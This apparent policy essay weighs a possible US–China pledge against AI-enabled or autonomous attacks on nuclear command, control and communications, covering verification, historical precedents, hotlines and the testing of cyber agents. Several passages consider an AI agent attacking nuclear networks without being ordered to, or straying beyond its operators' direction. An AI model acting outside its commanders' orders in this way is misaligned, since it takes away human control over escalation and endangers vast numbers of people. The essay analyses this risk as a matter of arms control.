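In spring 2023, Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. All were Democrats except Buck, a Republican. The bill would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control. Neither chamber passed it before that Congress ended in January 2025.

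In the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, Congress enacted a softer version of the idea, a statement of policy rather than a ban on spending. Under that policy, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

Both texts govern only America's own weapons, so an attack on China's nuclear command would violate neither, even if an AI agent chose to make it. Because legislators could support these measures without taking any target away from American commanders, their support is weak evidence that Congress would accept limits on attacking others. Perry World House observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself.

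### China's official position

Chinese officials have called for human control of military AI since at least 2021, when they told a UN conference on conventional weapons in a written submission that "relevant weapon systems" must remain under human control and that people must be able to suspend them at any time. In an arms control white paper of November 2025, China again called for human control of all relevant systems, to prevent unauthorised actions. Saalman points out that Xi had referred specifically to nuclear weapons a year before the white paper, and that China's return to the broader wording of 2021 left its position open to interpretation.

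The word "relevant" could cover an AI system for attacking American NC3, or it could exclude cyber tools entirely. Even if it covers such a system, the principle would forbid only attacks that no human had ordered. Beijing has also declined to endorse the declarations from two international summits on military AI, in 2023 and 2024. The 2024 declaration stressed human control over nuclear weapons. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Qi Haotian describes China's preference for rules that states draw up through the United Nations. Beijing would probably be reluctant to sign a text that Washington had written, whatever its content.

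China's nuclear policy gives it a stronger reason to want its command system protected. Beijing repeated in two white papers in 2025 that it would never use nuclear weapons first. Under that policy, it would have to send its launch order after an attack, when many of its transmitters and command posts may be gone. An American study that Saalman cites found that the order would most likely pass directly from the Central Military Commission, China's top military body, to the launch units. China has built the supporting command posts to survive, putting them underground, on road vehicles or in aircraft, but an attacker who cut the direct link could still isolate undamaged forces.

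China also has a much smaller arsenal. SIPRI estimated that it had around 620 warheads in 2026, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* (2026), while Mennesson and Harjani put the American total at about 3,700. If a first strike destroyed most of either country's arsenal, China would have far fewer weapons left than the United States would, so it would depend more on reaching every surviving crew. Arroyo and colleagues report that China's leaders still appear to consider themselves vulnerable to an American nuclear first strike. Trump's planned Golden Dome, a large expansion of missile defence, adds to that concern.

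This advantage may shrink. By January 2026 China had loaded hundreds of missiles into three new silo fields, and the November white paper lists early warning and rapid response among the capabilities it is building. A larger force that can fire on warning would rely less on communications that survive an attack and more on sensors that detect one. The pledge would also address only part of Beijing's fear, because the United States could still use AI to hunt mobile launchers.

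### What Chinese scholars want, and what the PLA may want

Two contributors to the collection by Xiao and colleagues write directly about AI and nuclear forces, and neither proposes a ban on attacking NC3. One of them, Sun Chenghao, wants the two governments to divide nuclear operations into steps, identify the risks at each and agree on red lines. He considers a complete ban on AI inside NC3 unrealistic and sees possible benefits in using it there. He would also extend the principle of human control to other strategic systems, starting with unofficial talks about which ones. But he thinks nuclear forces are too sensitive for much mutual transparency soon, and advises the governments to build on principles they already share before holding substantive military talks.

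Qi is more pessimistic about the competition, writing that neither country will willingly concede an advantage in military AI and that they could "win the race but lose security". He shares the worry that better surveillance could push the weaker side to fire early, and mentions mutual no-first-use pledges as one remedy. His most practical proposal is a narrow crisis channel for establishing whether an AI-related anomaly is real, local, faked or spreading. Officials would exchange the time of the incident, the sector affected, how confident they were about who caused it and what they had done to contain it, and leave blame for later. This could help after an attack on NC3, but both militaries could accept the channel without giving up the option to carry out such attacks.

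The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has its own reasons to keep that option. In a 2018 study of Chinese military writings for the American research organisation RAND, Jeffrey Engstrom found that the PLA expects to win a modern war by paralysing the enemy's system of forces, attacking the flow of information and the command centres, sensors and links that hold the system together. The theory concerns conventional war, but some of the American satellites and communications among its targets also serve nuclear forces. China publishes more about the principles of its nuclear policy than about its operational plans, and its public statements do not make clear whether the PLA would spare those systems.

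In a 2018 civilian analysis for the Tsinghua centre that would soon co-host the talks with Brookings, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng considered how a country could protect its retaliatory forces from AI-assisted reconnaissance. According to Saalman, their options included deception and attacks on the enemy's detection devices, though they warned that such measures could cause accidental escalation. A Chinese planner could therefore see blinding American sensors as a defensive act needed to protect China's deterrent, and be unwilling to forgo it.

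The PLA is making AI central to its plans. Yuan (2026) reports that the PLA has set 2035 as a milestone for modernisation, with "intelligentisation", its term for building AI into military operations, as one of the main pillars. Saalman lists signs that these plans extend to systems connected with nuclear forces. A PLA unit reportedly ordered an AI-based platform for detecting cyber threats in 2020, and researchers at an air force academy have reportedly worked on predicting the flight of hypersonic weapons. The US Air Force's nuclear weapons centre lists its main NC3 system as one of the places where AI could be useful. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists workshop heard that older, rule-based AI already combines data for early warning.

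Much of Saalman's evidence concerns systems that could use AI rather than confirmed uses. Still, it suggests that neither military would agree to keep AI out of its own NC3. A pledge not to attack the other side's NC3 would not require that, and could even become more attractive as the militaries adopt AI. Both countries would then have a new weakness to protect, since an attacker could corrupt a warning system's training data, as Mennesson and Harjani warn.

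China's general reluctance to negotiate over nuclear weapons is a separate obstacle. It has long refused to join the United States and Russia in talks on limiting arsenals, arguing that the countries with far more weapons should cut first. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks with Washington to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. Colby said in August 2026 that talks with China were still "realistic", according to Defense Daily's *Colby*, but this was only an American hope. A pledge on NC3 would not require China to limit its warheads or reveal how many it has, but it might require some discussion of what counts as NC3, which Chinese officials could also resist.

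### Do unequal forces make restraint unacceptable?

The case for restraint rests on mutual vulnerability. If neither country can disarm the other, an attack on NC3 offers little protection and could bring about the nuclear strike it was meant to prevent. Acton doubts that an American damage-limitation operation would work against China, and the growth of China's arsenal makes success less likely. If Chinese leaders expect an attack to cut them off from their missile crews, they can also authorise the crews in advance to fire. Jones notes that a nuclear command system must be able to stop nuclear operations as well as start them. An American attack on China's system could therefore prevent Chinese leaders from ordering a ceasefire that Washington needed.

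Defenders of the American option can argue that it is valuable even if it works imperfectly. Destroying or delaying even some of China's missiles could save a very large number of lives, and Chinese leaders who are unsure of their deterrent may take fewer risks. On this view, the United States would give up part of a mission it has paid for, while China, which has no comparable mission, would give up much less. The argument depends mainly on how Beijing responds to uncertainty about its deterrent, which might make it more cautious in peacetime but more likely to fire early in a war. The option would then look better to people concerned with everyday deterrence than to those concerned with how a war would unfold.

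The exchange is also less lopsided than a comparison of nuclear arsenals suggests. The PLA would have to spare satellites that help American defences intercept its conventional missiles. The United States, fighting thousands of kilometres from home, would depend heavily on space and long-distance communications, so it could gain a good deal if these were protected. But it would gain this only if the pledge covered dual-use systems, which would require both militaries to give up the most conventional targets. A pledge limited to purely nuclear links would restrict commanders less, but China would get most of the benefit.

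American officials have more reason than Chinese officials to reject a narrow ban on AI-enabled attacks, and both militaries have reason to reject a broad one. Both sides could much more easily accept a ban on autonomous attacks, because their officers could still order AI-assisted operations against nuclear command and control. Both governments also already endorse human control in general terms. The militaries would mainly be giving up attacks by AI systems acting outside their commanders' orders, which commanders have little reason to want.

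## Could such a pledge be verified, and would it help if it could not?

Neither military could tell with much confidence whether the other was keeping such a pledge. Perkovich and colleagues considered a ban on all cyber intrusions into core NC3 and concluded that it would be "extremely difficult" for either government to prove its own restraint or to check the other's. A ban limited to AI-enabled attacks would be even harder to check, because an investigator would also have to show how the intruder got in.

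### What inspectors could see

Nuclear arms control relies on things that inspectors can measure. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons from their warheads. A cyber weapon has no such signature. It consists of code and knowledge of a flaw in someone else's system, and its owner can copy it in seconds, store it anywhere and write another after inspectors leave. Specialists also cannot yet examine an AI model and agree on what harm it might do.

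Inspection would also reveal secrets that the other side could use. If American officials showed Chinese inspectors their tools for entering Chinese networks, to prove that none was meant for NC3, China would fix the flaws those tools exploit. If China let outsiders search its nuclear networks for intruders, the inspectors would learn where to attack. There is no declared stock of weapons to inspect either, because Beijing declines to discuss its offensive cyber capabilities. According to Perkovich and colleagues, the Chinese view questions about capabilities as another form of spying if they come before there is trust.

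In practice, the victim's own security staff would have to check whether the pledge was being kept. If they found an intrusion, they would need to establish who was responsible, and hackers can plant false evidence. The malware that struck the 2018 Winter Olympics contained forged traces pointing to North Korea, but investigators eventually traced it to Russia. Russian hackers have also taken over Iranian hackers' tools and used them against targets in at least 35 countries. Investigators solved both cases, but a president who had just lost a relay station in a war over Taiwan could not wait for such an investigation.

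### Telling spies from attackers

Even correctly identifying an intruder would not show what it wanted. An attacker must first explore a network from the inside, and the tools for exploring it are largely interchangeable with those for attacking it. "When you are in, you are in," says a veteran cyber operator quoted by Perkovich and colleagues.

Finding an implant, a piece of software that an intruder leaves behind, may reveal little about whether the intruder was preparing an attack or spying. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that out of 1,000 intrusions into NC3, 100 are preparations for an attack and 900 are espionage. A certain implant appears in 80% of the attack preparations (80 cases) and 40% of the espionage cases (360). Of the 440 intrusions with the implant, 80 are attack preparations, so finding it raises the chance of attack preparation from 10% to about 18%.

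Espionage is still more than four times as likely an explanation, but leaders might not accept an 18% chance that someone is preparing to cut them off from their nuclear forces. The next table keeps the two detection rates and changes the mix of intrusions. Its numbers are also invented.

| Situation | Attack preparations | Espionage cases | Chance that the implant means attack preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
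| No pledge | 100 | 900 | 18% |
| A pledge not to attack halves attack preparation | 50 | 900 | 10% |
| A pledge not to intrude at all halves attack preparation and cuts espionage by two-thirds | 50 | 300 | 25% |
| A crisis in which half of all intrusions are attack preparations | 500 | 500 | 67% |

A pledge not to attack could make each discovery of an intrusion less alarming. If the pledge also covered spying, discoveries would fall from 440 to 160 in this example, but each would be more alarming because most of the harmless explanations would be gone. This is a drawback of the broader commitment that Perkovich's group considered, although fewer intrusions would also mean fewer chances for something to go wrong.

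These figures assume that the victim knows the true mix of intrusions, which nobody does. If Chinese leaders thought that Washington had signed in bad faith, their estimate would stay at 18% even if American hackers kept to the pledge. In a crisis, it would probably move towards the figure in the last row, with or without a pledge.

A pledge could make an implant capable of disruption stronger evidence of attack preparation only by changing the tools spies use. If both countries agreed to spy with tools that cannot disrupt anything, such an implant might appear in just 10% of espionage cases, and if one were found, there would then be a 47% chance that its owner was preparing an attack. But finding a harmless tool would be only mildly reassuring, because an intruder with access can often bring in a more dangerous one later.

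### Does it make sense to single out AI?

None of these estimates depends on whether the intruder used AI, which the victim might never know. If an AI model finds a flaw and a human hacker exploits it, the victim's records may look the same as if the human had found it. Great speed or many simultaneous intrusions might suggest AI, but a large team with ordinary automated tools could produce similar signs. Kahl's proposed pledge would also have to define how much use of AI is prohibited. A ban on any use would cover an analyst who had a model translate an intercepted document, while a ban on "substantial" use would let each government decide whether its own operations met that threshold.

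A deeper objection is that most of the danger comes from what is attacked, whatever the means. Chinese leaders who lose contact with their missile crews have the same reason to be afraid whether an AI agent, a human hacker or an ordinary missile cut the link. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a great deal of hype in claims about how far military AI will transform deterrence. If she is right, a pledge about AI could divert diplomatic effort from protecting the systems themselves. Perkovich and colleagues point out that a ban on attacking certain satellites by any means would avoid arguments over which weapons count.

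Defining the target is also hard. Their definition of NC3 includes the power supplies it depends on, which may also serve a town. The Pentagon is building a common network, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, to link sensors and commanders across the armed forces. Fujimoto and Benz note that integrating nuclear command is one of the five lines of effort in the network's strategy. A list of protected systems could therefore be out of date soon after the two governments exchanged it.

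The best reply to the objection is that AI adds the danger, described by Sisson, that a government may not control its own attack. According to the Reuters report on AsiaOne, Jiang worries that defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack. A ban on autonomous attacks would cover a case that a rule about targets would miss, in which a commander obeys the rule but releases an AI agent that enters a nuclear network without being directed there.

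Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) offers a political reply, suggesting that concern about AI has created momentum that nuclear arms control lacks. It also argues that an agreement could remain relevant for years despite rapid changes in AI, because militaries absorb new technology slowly. This argument is less convincing for cyber operations, where a better model can replace an old one without new ships or aircraft.

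Both replies support a ban on autonomous attacks better than they support Kahl's broader pledge. When a general deliberately orders an AI-assisted attack on a relay station, the danger comes mainly from the choice of target. The case for Kahl's pledge must therefore be either that AI could make such attacks easy enough to carry out against many systems at once, or that a promise about AI might lead to one about NC3 as a whole.

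### What an unverified pledge could still do

Some benefits would not depend on verifying the other country's compliance. Perkovich and colleagues recommend that each government review its cyber operations for their political, technical, operational, intelligence and legal consequences, and note that it could do so in complete secrecy. A pledge would give the reviewers a specific question. Before American commanders disabled the relay station, a lawyer would have to ask whether it was part of China's NC3, and someone would have to look for nuclear traffic. The operation might still go ahead, but a senior official would know the risks.

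These internal effects might be unequal. American participants in Perkovich's group saw no sign that China reviews its cyber operations as the United States does. American rules can also change. A 2018 presidential directive reportedly made offensive operations easier to approve. An analysis published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calls China's record of keeping arms control commitments poor. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* accepts dialogue and voluntary norms but opposes binding commitments that a competitor might not reciprocate. If only American lawyers took the pledge seriously, American commanders would lose options that their Chinese counterparts kept. Supporters can answer that the United States benefits from knowing what it is about to attack, whatever China does.

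A public pledge would make a breach more politically damaging, because neither government could describe an intrusion into nuclear command as normal espionage if both had renounced it. But to accuse the other, the victim would have to reveal that someone had entered its most sensitive networks, and perhaps how it found out, so it might keep quiet. In a major war, the prospect of embarrassment would do little to deter either government.

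Even without verification, the two countries might comply out of self-interest. Many of the specialists Perkovich's group consulted thought neither country would gain from disrupting the other's nuclear command except in the most extreme circumstances. If leaders share this view, the pledge helps them turn down a subordinate who proposes such an attack. It will probably not restrain leaders who have already decided that nuclear war is likely. An unverified pledge therefore seems most useful in peacetime and early in a crisis, particularly against operations that leaders would have rejected if they had understood them. It could do harm if planners relied on it and neglected their own defences.

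### Three precedents

In September 2015 Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking. They set up a dialogue on cybercrime but no inspections. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, though the decline began about a year before the agreement. In 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was well outside the agreement's terms. So the agreement may have reinforced the decline for a while, but the decline didn't last. Washington could also take years to investigate commercial theft and then respond with prosecutions or sanctions, but that kind of response would be of little use against an attack on nuclear command in the middle of a war. A pledge not to attack nuclear command might still hold better than the 2015 agreement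 did, because stealing designs is profitable and fairly safe, while attacking nuclear command could get the attacker's own cities destroyed.

In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992. There are no inspections, and each country reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list. Even so, neither is known to have broken the agreement, including during the fighting of 1999 and May 2025. But it covers reactors, fuel plants and stores of radioactive material, which are mostly fixed sites of little use in a short conventional war, and an attack on one could spread radiation across the border. It does not cover command centres, so the Indian missile that hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command in 2025 did not breach it.

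The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to protect systems closer to NC3. In their 1972 arms control agreements, each promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", chiefly the satellites that counted missiles. Later treaties repeated the promise, including New START, which expired in February 2026. The ban covered any method of interference, and no serious breach is well established. But other events could easily have looked like a breach. In 1975, intense infrared light from Soviet territory dazzled American warning satellites and prompted speculation about lasers, but American officials concluded that the source was burning gas pipelines.

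Both Cold War superpowers needed those satellites to enforce limits they wanted to keep. The United States and China have no such treaty to lose by interfering. A satellite is also a separate object in a known orbit, while an intruder can sit undetected in a shared computer network for months. The superpowers also never fought a war in which blinding each other's satellites would have helped win a battle. The precedents suggest that unverified restraint can last when the targets are easy to identify and attacking them would bring little advantage. A shared relay station in the Taiwan case meets neither condition, though a few dedicated warning satellites might come closer.

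### Alerts and hotlines

Lonergan accepts that the AI dialogue and incident channel announced in 2026 would not restrain either country's AI or change the balance of power. She would judge them by whether they make the two governments more transparent to each other and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation. The lack of verification matters less by this standard, because a warning can be useful even if neither government has promised anything.

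Chinese experts are more doubtful that such measures can come first. Xiao Qian, replying to Sisson, writes that confidence-building on AI requires the two countries to move beyond the security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. American officials tend to see practical steps as the way to build trust, while Chinese officials want trust to be established before taking those steps.

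The incident channel is meant for serious incidents involving each country's own models. As of mid-November 2026, public statements had still not specified who would staff it or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The channel could help if an American agent strayed into a Chinese nuclear network and its operators noticed. An assurance that this was an accident would not be very convincing on its own, but American officials could make it more credible by telling China how to find and remove the agent. Doing so would end their access to the network, which a government preparing an attack would be reluctant to give up.

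A proposal on the website Lawfare takes the US–Soviet hotline agreement of 1963 and accidents agreement of 1971 as models for AI. Under the 1971 agreement, each superpower promised to notify the other immediately if it detected signs of interference with its own missile-warning systems or their communications that could create a risk of nuclear war. That put the duty to report on the victim, who is likely to notice the interference first. Perkovich similarly suggests that a country could report an intruder in its core NC3 and expect it to withdraw, but the intruder would also learn from the report that it had found something important.

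For any of these messages to work, someone on the other side would have to receive it. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) describes China's poor record of taking American calls in a crisis. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Jiang Zemin refused Clinton's call for several days. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin. David Sedney, who negotiated the military hotline for the Pentagon, told Fortune (2023) that Chinese officers answered test calls and holiday greetings but were very reluctant to use the line for anything substantive.

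Freeman and McFarland give three reasons for China's reluctance to use hotlines in a crisis. Chinese leaders suspect that hotlines encourage the United States to take more risks near China, just as seatbelts might encourage drivers to speed. Chinese strategists also see crises as opportunities to gain leverage. Finally, officials below the top leadership cannot safely talk to a foreign government until the leaders have settled on a response, which may take days.

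The line worked in the autumn of 2020, when Mark Milley, the top American general, used it to assure his Chinese counterpart that Trump was not about to provoke a conflict before the election. Freeman and McFarland suggest that China welcomed the call because it thought American military action might be imminent. An unexplained failure in its nuclear command would create a similar fear, so Beijing might be more willing to listen than it was about the balloon. But Milley's call came in peacetime, and unofficial contacts had already told the Pentagon what China was worried about. During a war, Chinese leaders could easily suspect that a reassuring call was part of the attack.

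Freeman and McFarland also discuss a text-based line, on which a junior officer could acknowledge a message without replying to it. Such a line would suit an incident in NC3 fairly well, because Chinese technicians could act on instructions for removing a stray agent before their leaders had decided how to reply.

### Testing agents and separating networks

Each government could also reduce the danger on its own. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, see no simple way to verify promises of human control and propose measurable safety goals, such as keeping the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below one in ten million a year. Engineers would estimate the chance that each safeguard fails and combine the results. Their proposal covers a country's own nuclear command, but a military could similarly test its cyber agents by releasing them many times into a simulated network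 next to a nuclear one and counting how often they cross into it. The other government would have to trust the results, and the simulation might omit a connection through which an agent could reach the real nuclear network. The tests could still expose a dangerous agent before anyone used it.

Separating nuclear from conventional networks would help more in the Taiwan case. If the relay station carried only conventional orders, China would know that losing it had not cut off any nuclear brigade, whatever the Americans had intended. Beijing would not need to trust Washington or find out whether AI was involved. Perkovich and colleagues list isolation and backup channels among the ways to protect NC3, and one of the Chinese participants recommended both.

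Separating nuclear and conventional networks costs money, though, and a dedicated nuclear network may be easier for an enemy to identify. China may also think that mixing the two deters attacks on its conventional forces. The Pentagon is moving toward a common network because commanders want to share data quickly. Extra backups would require less rebuilding than separation and would give leaders another way to reach their crews while they worked out what had happened. An adversary might see even backups as preparation for fighting a nuclear war, but China would have less reason to fear an American backup line than an American tool for cutting Chinese lines.
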